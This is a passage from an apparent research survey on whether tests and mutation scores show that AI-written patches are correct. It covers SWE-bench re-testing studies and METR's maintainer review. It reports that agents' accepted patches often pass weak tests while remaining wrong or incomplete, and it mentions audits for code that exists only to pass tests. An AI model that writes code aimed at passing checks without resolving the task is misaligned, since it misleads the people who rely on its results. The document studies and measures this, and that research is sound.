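These figures use the share of all mutants killed. Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share killed among mutants in the code that a suite runs, which measures how thoroughly the suite tests that code. Suppose one suite covers 50% of a program and kills 80% of the mutants there, while another covers 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are evenly spread, the second suite kills more overall, 42% against 40%, but the first tests the code it runs more thoroughly. Among suites of equal size, coverage generally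 had a low correlation with thoroughness and a moderate one with total kills, so the paper's title fits thoroughness better. The low correlation is not very surprising, because the thoroughness score leaves out the code that a suite never runs, where coverage is most informative.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, did a similar experiment with real faults. They used 231 of the Java faults that Just and colleagues had collected and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault, they pooled human-written and generated tests, then drew 10,000 suites of random sizes from the pool and 10,000 more at each of 20 fixed sizes. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, and roughly between 0.05 and 0.20 when it was fixed.

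But among suites of equal size, the top tenth by mutation score detected the fault significantly more often than suites in general for 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults. In these cases, their detection rate was higher by an average of 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. Raising the mutation score can therefore improve fault detection considerably, even though the score is a poor predictor across the whole range.

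Papadakis and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants. They compared each mutant with the real fault using the Ochiai coefficient, which is 1 if exactly the same tests detect both and 0 if no test does:

```text
similarity = (tests that detect both)
             / √(tests that detect the mutant × tests that detect the fault)
```

About half of the Java faults had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more. But only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5, so a suite's mutation score depends mostly on mutants with a similarity of 0.5 or less.

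### Why the studies disagree

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference as Inozemtseva and Holmes's paper, compared the test suites of many open-source projects. Statement coverage was the best predictor of mutant kills there, and adding suite size did not improve the prediction. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, set out to explain such contradictions. Their group included authors from three of the four disputed studies, which made different comparisons and assumptions:

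| Study | Suites compared | Treatment of suite size | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* | Suites from 250 different projects | Uses project size in its place | The model includes the differences between projects that matter |
| Just and colleagues | Pairs that differ in one test, and suites generated within a time limit | Ignores it and controls for coverage | The number of tests has no important effect of its own |
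| Inozemtseva and Holmes | Random subsets of one project's tests | Compares suites with equal numbers of tests | Random subsets resemble suites that people write |
| Papadakis and colleagues | Random subsets of written and generated tests | Compares suites with equal numbers of tests | A fall in the correlation shows that size was the cause |

The assumption in the last row is the most doubtful. Papadakis and colleagues treat suite size as a confounder, meaning that it produces both high scores and fault detection. But a developer who writes tests to kill surviving mutants also ends up with a larger suite. In that case, the extra tests are how a higher score leads to more detected faults, so holding their number fixed removes part of the effect. The correlations would look the same under either account. Chen and colleagues add that the number of tests is a poor measure of effort, because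 one test may contain a single check or dozens.

There is also an arithmetic problem. A suite either detects a given fault or does not, and the correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous score cannot reach 1. If the score follows a normal distribution and a share p of suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is:

```text
r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2π p(1 − p))
```

Here z is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area above it. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. In the 90% case, even a perfect relationship would count as only moderate by the usual rules of thumb.

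Chen and colleagues show the effect on three of the faults:

- **Closure-100:** 23 of 6,068 tests detect it. A random suite with 10% of the tests includes at least one of them 91% of the time, which limits the correlation to 0.56. The observed value was 0.31.
- **Chart-24:** 1,998 tests detect it, so practically every suite does. With no variation left to explain, the correlation at fixed sizes was 0.
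- **Lang-51:** only one test detects it. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.70 at fixed sizes and 0.39 when size varied, the opposite of what a confounder should produce.

This criticism undermines the claim that the relationship is weak, but does not show that it is strong. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a different experiment on the 231 Java faults. They picked developer-written tests at random and kept a test only if it ran new code. In a separate run, they kept a test only if it killed a new mutant. At equal size, suites chosen by coverage detected at least as many faults as suites chosen by mutants, and both did better than random selection. Coverage stops being useful for choosing tests once the selected tests run everything that the full suite runs, but surviving mutants can still be used to choose more. The best method was to use coverage first and then mutants, much as Google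 does. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) similarly reports that about half of the generated tests that caught faults missed by existing tests added no coverage.

Surviving mutants and unexecuted lines therefore help show where a suite needs more tests. None of these experiments converts a coverage or mutation score into the chance that a passing patch is correct. That would also require knowing the mix of mistakes in the submitted patches, and the real faults in these experiments all came from human programmers working on established projects.

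### Mutants written by language models

Language models can write faults that no fixed mutation operator would produce. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites an evaluation by Wang and colleagues in which mutants from GPT-4 improved the detection of real faults by nearly 30% over the best rule-based method.

Such comparisons depend on what counts as realistic. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* points out that many studies judge planted faults by how closely their text resembles real ones, such as by the number of tokens changed. In the late-fee function, changing `>` to `>=` and changing 3 to 4 in the condition each alter one token, but only the second produces a wrong fee. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) instead uses measures of behaviour, including whether the tests that expose a real bug also kill the mutants, the share of mutants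 coupled to real bugs, and the Ochiai coefficient.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined whether a model writes more useful mutants when it can see the existing tests. The experiment used the Python exercises in HumanEval and MBPP. A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed all the original tests but failed the much larger test suites of EvalPlus, which extends both collections.

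| Source of mutants | Verified faults, HumanEval | Verified faults, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Language model that does not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The verified faults from all three sources failed a similar share of the extended tests, so they were about equally subtle. These rates measure how efficiently each method finds gaps in a test suite, not whether the mutants resemble the mistakes that programmers or coding agents make. They also show that passing the tests on these exercises means little when the author of the code has seen the tests and is looking for gaps. For these exercises, EvalPlus can confirm that a surviving mutant is wrong. Most software projects have no second, larger test suite, so someone has to decide whether each survivor is a fault or an equivalent program. When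 Yu and colleagues used model-written mutants to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified, they had three language models vote on whether each mutant was equivalent to the reference fix.

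## Accepted patches tested again

Several groups have applied a stricter standard to patches that a benchmark had accepted. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified alone, the share of accepted patches that fail the stricter standard ranges from 1% to 30% across studies. The range is wide because the groups studied different agents, put different amounts of effort into finding faults and disagreed about what counts as a fault.

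### From program repair to SWE-bench

The problem is older than coding agents. Automated program repair tools alter a faulty program until its tests pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe what researchers found in 2015 when they examined the resulting patches. Qi and colleagues found that most passing patches had the same effect as deleting some of the program's functionality. For example, if a program crashes while saving a file, removing the save function stops the crash, and the tests pass unless one of them opens the saved file. Martinez and colleagues read 84 passing patches for real Java faults and judged only 11 correct. Smith and colleagues showed that tests the tool has not seen can help expose wrong patches.

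Program repair tools run the tests while they search for a patch, so a patch can pass the tests without fixing the fault. Researchers call this overfitting. Agents on SWE-bench don't see the tests used to grade their patches, so the results from program repair might not apply to these agents.

Language models showed early signs of a similar problem. In 2023, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus by adding many more tests to the short exercises in HumanEval and MBPP, about 80 times as many for HumanEval. The new tests caught wrong solutions that the original ones had accepted. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues read one agent's accepted SWE-bench patches for SWE-Bench+. They removed patches that had passed because of weak tests or whose solutions had leaked to the agent. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. Because a patch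 copied from a leaked solution can be correct, the drop does not measure how many patches were wrong. The result also comes from a weak agent on the original SWE-bench, before OpenAI's developers screened the tasks.

### Comparing each patch with the reference fix

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, written by the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with the reference fix, a gap that Brand and Denain had noted. Wang and colleagues first ran all the other test files too, and counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference fix passed. They repeated these tests 20 times to exclude any that fail at random, and ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on spaces at the end of a line.

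Sixty-eight patches (7.8%) failed tests that were already in the projects, so a benchmark could catch such patches by running those tests. In django-13279, for instance, CodeStory changed how Django encodes session data, and its patch failed a test of the function that decodes the data.

To find faults that no existing test catches, Wang and colleagues developed PatchDiff, a form of differential testing. It searches for a test that gives different results on two versions of the project, one with the agent's patch and one with the reference fix:

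1. The program runs the project's tests on both versions and records which functions call which. It looks for functions that a developer's test calls directly and that lead to the changed code, and selects up to ten with the shortest chains of calls.
2. For each function, GPT-4o mini receives both patches and the surrounding code. It writes ten test files that should pass on one version and fail on the other.
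3. If a test file doesn't separate the versions and some of its tests fail on both, the model gets up to two chances to repair it.
4. The program runs each remaining test 20 times on each version. It keeps a test only if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). One was CodeStory's patch for the task sympy-22714. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, checks points in the plane and rejects any with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that it also rejected the point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off, because the check then treated every coordinate as imaginary. The reference fix repairs the check, but CodeStory's patch puts it under `if evaluate:`, which skips it when automatic evaluation is off.

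CodeStory's patch makes the user's example work, so it passes the original tests. PatchDiff's test turns evaluation off and tries to create a point with the coordinates i and 1. The old program and the reference fix both raise the error, but CodeStory's patch accepts the point, so it has removed a safeguard that used to work.

Other differences are harder to judge. In matplotlib-25311, a plotting library could not save certain figures to a file because they contained a link to the window that displayed them. CodeStory's patch drops this link before saving and leaves it empty after loading, while the reference fix makes it available again. The issue text doesn't specify which should happen.

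Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 patches. One researcher compared each patch with the issue text, the reference fix and the test results, and discussed doubtful cases with another. They judged 22 patches (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the wrong patches had broken something unrelated to the issue, as in the SymPy example, and six had fixed only part of the problem.

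The estimate for all passing patches combines this sample with the projects' own tests, which had caught 23 wrong patches that PatchDiff missed:

```text
260 × 22/77 ≈ 74 wrong patches among those that behave differently
74 + 23     = 97 wrong patches in all
97 / 877    ≈ 11%
```

Sampling error alone could put this figure anywhere between about 8% and 14%. The 51 undecided patches could change it more, because the estimate counts them all as correct. If they were all wrong, the figure would be 31%.

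Wang and colleagues give two figures for how much the wrong patches inflate the agents' scores. The figure is 6.4 percentage points in the body of the paper, but 6.2 in its abstract and in the abstract for the ICSE 2026 conference. The 6.4 figure fits the other results better, since 11.0% of the agents' average score of 58.5% is 6.4 points.

### Strengthening the tests of each task

PatchDiff needs a new search for every patch. An alternative is to write better tests once for each task, which anyone can then rerun on later patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to choose where to add new tests in a project's test files and then to write about 60 versions of them. If an agent's patch and the reference fix gave different results, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were too weak.

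The task seaborn-3010 shows what they were looking for. The function in question fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the issue asks it to cope with missing data. IBM's agent SWE-1.0 removed the missing values from each column separately:

```python
y = data["y"].dropna()
x = data["x"].dropna()
if x.shape[0] != y.shape[0]:
    raise ValueError("x and y must have the same number of non-missing values")
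```

In the original test, x and y are missing in the same rows, so the columns still have equal lengths and the patch passes. UTBoost's test has one row in which only x is missing. The reference fix drops the whole row, but the agent's patch stops with an error.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with tests that were too weak. Of the 584 accepted patches for these tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed new tests. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because it excludes the tasks where the researchers found no weakness.

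They also found a fault in the grading program, which reads test results from a log. It misread the names of tests whose entries ran over two lines, so some results were not counted. Fixing this exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified without any new tests. Together, the new tests and the corrected program caught 169 wrong patches there and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks from the original benchmark.

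Boxi Yu, who led this work, also led *SWE-ABS*, the project that caught the 25 faulty patches for django-10973. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages.

The coverage stage looks for relevant code that the tests don't run. GPT-5 first writes new tests from the issue text, the reference fix and the original tests, then loosens any that depend on details of the reference fix. A technique called program slicing then identifies the lines in the same function or class that supply values to the changed code or use values from it. If the tests miss some of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests to reach them.

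The mutant stage looks for faults in code that the tests do run. GPT-5 writes up to two deliberately wrong patches per task, called mutants, that pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is really wrong. Yu and colleagues checked the verdicts on 100 mutants by hand and agreed with 98. If a wrong mutant passes the tests from the coverage stage, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If a harmless mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

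One mutant came from astropy-14365, which concerns a file format that marks missing values with the word `NO`. To resolve the issue, the program must accept this word in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepts `NO` and `no`, the only forms in the original tests, but not `No`. A coverage tool would not find this gap, because `No` runs the same line of code as the tested forms.

Yu and colleagues measured each step by its effect on the accepted patches of the 30 leading agents:

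| Tests | Tasks where at least one accepted patch fails | Average fall in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first set of tests | 190 | 10.3 |
| After the coverage stage | 198 | 11.3 |
| After the mutant stage | 251 | 14.6 |

Most of the effect came from showing a capable model the reference fix and asking it for more tests. Covering the missed lines added little, but the mutants exposed weak tests in another 53 tasks (44 according to the text accompanying the table).

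The final tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches, or 19.8%. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. A task counts as affected if the tests reject even one accepted patch, so the share of affected tasks, 50.2%, depends on how many agents take part. In a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had solved, 97 were affected.

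### Checking for tests that are too strict

A test that a model writes while looking at the reference fix can reject a correct patch that works differently. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found this fault in 53 of them. In pytest-7205, a testing tool crashed when displaying certain binary data. The reference fix shows at most 42 characters of the data, and one of GPT-5's tests failed any patch that showed more, although the issue text does not mention this limit.

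Yu and colleagues corrected or removed these tests before calculating the 19.8%. They also report a figure excluding rejections from the 53 tasks: 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. Almost a quarter of the rejections therefore come from tasks whose original tests were unfair, and those rejections are valid only if the corrections removed every unfair requirement. The lower figure is safer, though it counts every patch for the 53 tasks as correct.

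Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 tasks a false negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with an unfair test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Measuring the latter would require patches that someone had independently judged correct.

They also read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to logic errors and 35 to incomplete fixes. Some were clearly wrong. In sphinx-8265, where a documentation tool has to turn Python expressions back into text, one agent's patch turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python. But this exercise doesn't show how many rejections were justified, because it was meant to classify errors and none of the named categories was for patches that might be correct.

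### Tests based on the task text

Yao and colleagues tried to avoid unfair tests by separating two jobs that the reference fix does in the earlier methods. In their method, TestJack, the task text determines what a test may demand, and the reference fix only confirms that the expected result is right. A patch counts as wrong if there is a test that meets three conditions:

- The test checks something that the task text requires.
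- The reference fix passes the test.
- The patch fails it.

A GPT-5.5 agent audits one patch at a time. It sets up three copies of the project: one with the patch, one with the reference fix and one with neither. It divides the task text into requirements and notes which ones the original tests check. It then examines the parts of the patch that those tests never run, looks for code that serves only to pass the tests, and writes a test for every fault it suspects. A second agent compares these new tests with the task text and discards any that check for more than the text requires. It may not infer requirements from the reference fix.

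One patch that failed the audit was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record the image files that belong to each album, and its description explicitly requires a new database column to store their locations. GPT-5.6-sol added the corresponding field to the program but never created the column, so the server could not store the locations it had collected. SWE-Bench Pro grades this task with a single test, which checks that the server detects an image file in a folder. Navidrome's existing database tests fail on the patch because the column doesn't exist, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

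Requirements that the task text only implies are harder to judge. Yao and colleagues use the models themselves to decide what a reader could be expected to infer. They count a missed requirement against a patch if most models meet it, and blame the task text if most models miss it.

In one task, for example, a monitoring program declares a service recovered after a set number of successful checks, then sends a report that includes a counter. The reference fix resets the counter to 0 before sending the report, while all seven accepted patches send the completed count of 2. Both behaviors are reasonable, so the seven patches did not count as wrong. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can also excuse real mistakes, because models may all miss the same problem or skip work that tests seem unlikely to check.

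They applied the audit to 4,487 accepted patches from recent Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models and found 1,545 (34.4%) wrong. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro take their tasks from the history of real projects, while the tasks in the other three benchmarks are new. The last column below follows from the published counts, on the assumption that every patch that failed the original tests was also wrong:

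| Benchmark | Accepted patches | Found wrong | Share of accepted patches that are wrong | Share of wrong patches that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

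The overall figure of 34.4% mainly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the wrong patches. Without it, the rate is 18.6%.

DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have the highest rates even though their developers wrote new tests to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks. Yao and colleagues conclude that careful test design does not remove the problem. As the last column shows, the original tests of all five benchmarks accepted about a quarter of the wrong patches, which suggests that the rates differ because some benchmarks had more wrong patches to begin with. GPT-5.6-sol failed only 195 of its 1,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, so there were few wrong patches for the tests to miss. On DeepSWE, 3,388 of 6,236 attempts failed. By Bayes' rule, a passing patch is less likely to be correct on a harder benchmark, where the base rate of correct patches is lower, even if the tests are equally good.

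Some of the patches that failed the original tests were probably correct, because benchmark tests can reject correct patches. Counting these patches as correct would lower the total number of wrong patches and raise the percentages in the last column, by a different amount for each benchmark.

Harder tasks also tend to have more requirements. According to the auditing agent's instructions, a task typically has 15 to 60 testable requirements. Suppose the original tests leave 30 of them unchecked and a patch has a 98% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. The patch then has a 45% chance of violating at least one.

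### Why the rates differ on the same tasks

All of these groups worked on SWE-bench Verified, so their results for its 500 tasks can be compared directly:

| Source | Accepted patches | Reason for rejecting a patch | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, using UTBoost's tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | It fails a new test | 1.0% |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 from GPT-5.6-sol | It violates the task text | 7.6% |
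| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | It fails another of the project's tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | A reader is certain that it is wrong (estimate from a sample) | about 11% |
| Yu and colleagues, using their own tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | It fails a new test | 19.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | It behaves differently from the reference fix | 29.6% |

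The effect of search effort is clearest in the two results from Yu and colleagues, because both cover the same patches. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of them and the newer tests rejected 2,184. Both methods cost only a few dollars per task, but the newer one used a stronger model and aimed its tests at specific gaps. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the open model GLM-4.7 on 50 tasks, the resulting tests still affected 31 tasks but reduced the agents' average score by 15.9 points instead of 19.4.

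Wang and colleagues compared PatchDiff with two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 patches. PatchDiff exposed a difference in 56 of them. Pynguin and CoverUp exposed none, mainly because they often failed to produce a working test. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a patch is correct, unless the same search has found faults in similar patches.

The model that wrote the patches also matters. Yu and colleagues published results for 29 models that worked only through a command line. Four of them show the pattern, with the last column calculated in the same way as before:

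| Model | Original score | Score with the new tests | Share of accepted patches rejected | Share of wrong patches that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 71.8% | 56.8% | 21% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

Accepted patches from the strongest of the four models are the most likely to be correct, but the original tests are much less likely to detect this model's mistakes. Iyengar found the same pattern on the short exercises in HumanEval. However, a model's score is only loosely related to the share of its accepted patches that fail. gpt-oss-120b scored just 26.0%, but 22% of its accepted patches failed, about the same share as for GPT-5.2.

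This makes the low rate that Yao and colleagues found for GPT-5.6-sol hard to interpret. The model is newer than any that Yu and colleagues tested, so its patches may be better. But the rate may also be low because Yao and colleagues counted a fault only if it violated the task text. They did not run the SWE-ABS tests on their SWE-bench Verified patches, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

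### Whether a different patch is a wrong patch

A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix may be just as good, because programmers can solve a problem in more than one way. This is an objection to most of these numbers, and it clearly applies to the 29.6%. For every patch in their sample that Wang and colleagues could confirm as wrong, there were more than two they could not judge, even with a test that showed the difference in behavior.

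It may also apply to part of the 19.8%. Yao and colleagues ran the SWE-ABS method on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, where its tests rejected 248 accepted patches. Their audit found only half of these wrong. If the same were true on SWE-bench Verified, the 19.8% would shrink to about 10%, close to the estimate by Wang and colleagues. But the comparison may be unfair to SWE-ABS, since Yu and colleagues corrected its over-strict tests by hand and Yao and colleagues don't mention doing so. The audit can also miss faults, so some patches it cleared may have been wrong.

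A second experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how uncertain the audit's own verdicts are. To save money, they developed a cheaper version that audits up to three patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. They estimate that this reduces the cost by 85%, from roughly $9 per patch. On the same three benchmarks, the two versions gave these results for 2,931 accepted patches:

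| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong according to both versions | about 916 | 31% |
| Wrong according to the full audit only | about 349 | 12% |
| Wrong according to the cheaper version only | about 947 | 32% |
| Accepted by both versions | about 719 | 25% |

Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. By their rule for unstated requirements, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE had at least one ambiguous requirement. They report this classification only for the three benchmarks on which they ran the cheaper version. On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, all the patches came from a single model, so they could not compare models to find which requirements a reader would infer.

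They do not report how often a human reader would agree with the audit. Every rejected patch fails a test that the reference fix passes, and anyone can rerun that test. But a language model judged whether the task text requires what the test checks for. Even when that judgment is sound, the fault can be slight. One task is to build a store of web cookies, and its text specifies that cookies marked as secure may travel only over HTTPS. A patch by Claude Opus 4.8 also sends them over encrypted WebSocket connections, which violates the text but doesn't expose the cookies to eavesdroppers.

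The objection is weakest against the 7.8% of patches that failed the projects' existing tests. Developers wrote those tests to protect behaviour they wanted to keep, without knowing what any agent would submit. About 8% is therefore a reasonable lower limit for the three agents that Wang and colleagues studied. Their estimate of 11% adds only patches that a reader was certain about.

All of these methods can also miss faults, because they compare a patch's test results with those of the reference fix. If the developers and the agent made the same mistake, or overlooked the same part of the issue, the results match and the tests don't reveal the fault. The groups also judged only how the program behaves, but a project's maintainers may reject a patch that behaves correctly if it is hard to read or duplicates existing code.

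## Maintainers' judgments of patches that pass

A maintainer may reject a patch that passes the tests because it is wrong, meaning that the program misbehaves on some input, or because it is correct but unwelcome. For example, a function that looks up the number of days in February in a table of 400 entries can be right for every year, but a maintainer could still ask for the short calendar rule, which is easier to read. Better tests can expose only the wrong patches, because the unwelcome ones produce the right output. Reports about AI-written code often don't distinguish between these two reasons for rejection.

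### METR's study of 296 patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

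The review followed the normal routine on GitHub as closely as possible:

1. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. It first removed leftover debugging files, because nobody had told the agents to tidy up.
2. The maintainers worked in waves, and no issue appeared twice in the same wave. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch, although they may sometimes have guessed.
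3. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, and gave the main reason for a rejection. They also estimated how far the patch had come towards something they would merge, from 0 to 100%.

Because the maintainers saw some issues several times, their standards could have drifted. METR checked for this and found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient in later waves.

The main analysis covers the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, 265 according to the counts for each model. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, but OpenAI's developers had already screened these tasks for unfair tests.

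### The noise in human review

A rejection rate means little without knowing how often the same reviewers reject good work, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written reference fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

Most of the rejected human patches were close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches at least 80% of the way there. They seem to have disagreed with the original decisions mainly about finishing touches.

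METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate, the share of tasks for which the maintainers accepted its patch, by the rate for human patches:

```text
normalised merge rate = merge rate / 0.68
```

If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the model's normalised rate is 50%. The test scores need no correction because every reference fix passes the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this correction and 24.2 points below it afterwards. The two gaps imply the rates themselves. Dividing by 0.68 raised the average merge rate by 10.7 points, which is possible only if it was about 23% to begin with:

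| | Patch passes the tests | Maintainer accepts the patch | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 |
| Normalised | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 |

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 58%. METR's summary is that roughly half of passing patches are not good enough to merge, even after this adjustment.

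The normalised figure depends on how reviewers err. Dividing by 0.68 is right if they accept 68% of the patches that are as good as the human ones and none of the worse ones. If they also accept one in ten of the worse ones, only about half of the passing AI patches are as good as the human ones, rather than 58%.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true value between about 55% and 81%, which would change the 58% to between 72% and 49%. METR's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since their own projects had merged them, and this could have raised the baseline.

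METR still found a raw gap of 23.8 points under a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The normalised gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the difference between them could reflect how strict the reviewers were as easily as the projects' own standards.

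METR also estimated the human completion time of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success was measured by the tests and about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged it. These estimates are less stable than the merge rates because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths.

### Why maintainers rejected patches

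The review form separated faults in behaviour from objections to the code:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue correctly or contains bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated to the issue.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, ignores the project's standards or has similar defects.

A fourth category held rejections without a documented reason. METR charted the split for each model instead of giving one total, and the mix changed as models improved. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, many more patches passed the tests, but maintainers found core faults in more of the passing ones. Maintainers accepted few additional patches from Claude 4 Opus, but on many tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests, its patches had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's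 models in that respect.

The Decoder's news report on the study, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. A rejection for breaking other code also means that the program misbehaves, but a rejection for code quality does not. Fewer than half of the patches may therefore be wrong even if half would not be merged, so the finding need not contradict the lower error rates that researchers found by re-testing patches from the same benchmark.

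The maintainers also judged the patches by reading them, without running the tests. A maintainer who knows the project well may spot a fault that no generated test would reveal, but may also misread unfamiliar code. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues classified a patch as wrong, they had a failing test that anyone could rerun.

A merge also doesn't prove that a patch is correct. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and compared them with human ones in the same repositories. The odds that a merged change later needed a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of agent changes would. At the time of the merge, the changes that later needed fixing looked nearly the same as the others.

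Outside experiments, maintainers also leave pull requests unmerged for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analysed 8,106 attempted fixes by five agents. Some unmerged fixes failed tests or solved only part of the problem, while others went unmerged because of workflow or timing problems. Counting every unmerged patch as faulty would overstate how often agents write wrong code.

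### What the study leaves open

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it. The study therefore compares agents' first drafts with people's finished work. METR says it is not claiming that the models cannot satisfy maintainers, and thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems.

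The review conditions were also artificial. Projects usually run automated checks on every pull request, but these no longer worked on the old versions of the code. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and otherwise left them to judge the patches by reading them. It asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents because maintainers would often require tests in practice. Because all the issues were old, the maintainers may have applied today's standards to code from several years ago.

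The sample covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects and one agent program. The newest model sampled, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old, and the gap may have widened or narrowed since. METR estimated that merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap appeared to shrink in scikit-learn.

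### An earlier study of harder tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human judgment on 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's own researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none of them mergeable as written. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its core functionality. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

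Four rejections are too few to show that maintainers would accept such patches less often than the 39% found in the later study. Even at that rate, there is a 14% chance that they would reject all four. The standards also differed, since the 2025 reviewers counted missing tests as a failure and the 2026 maintainers ignored them.

### FrontierCode: a reviewer's standards as a grader

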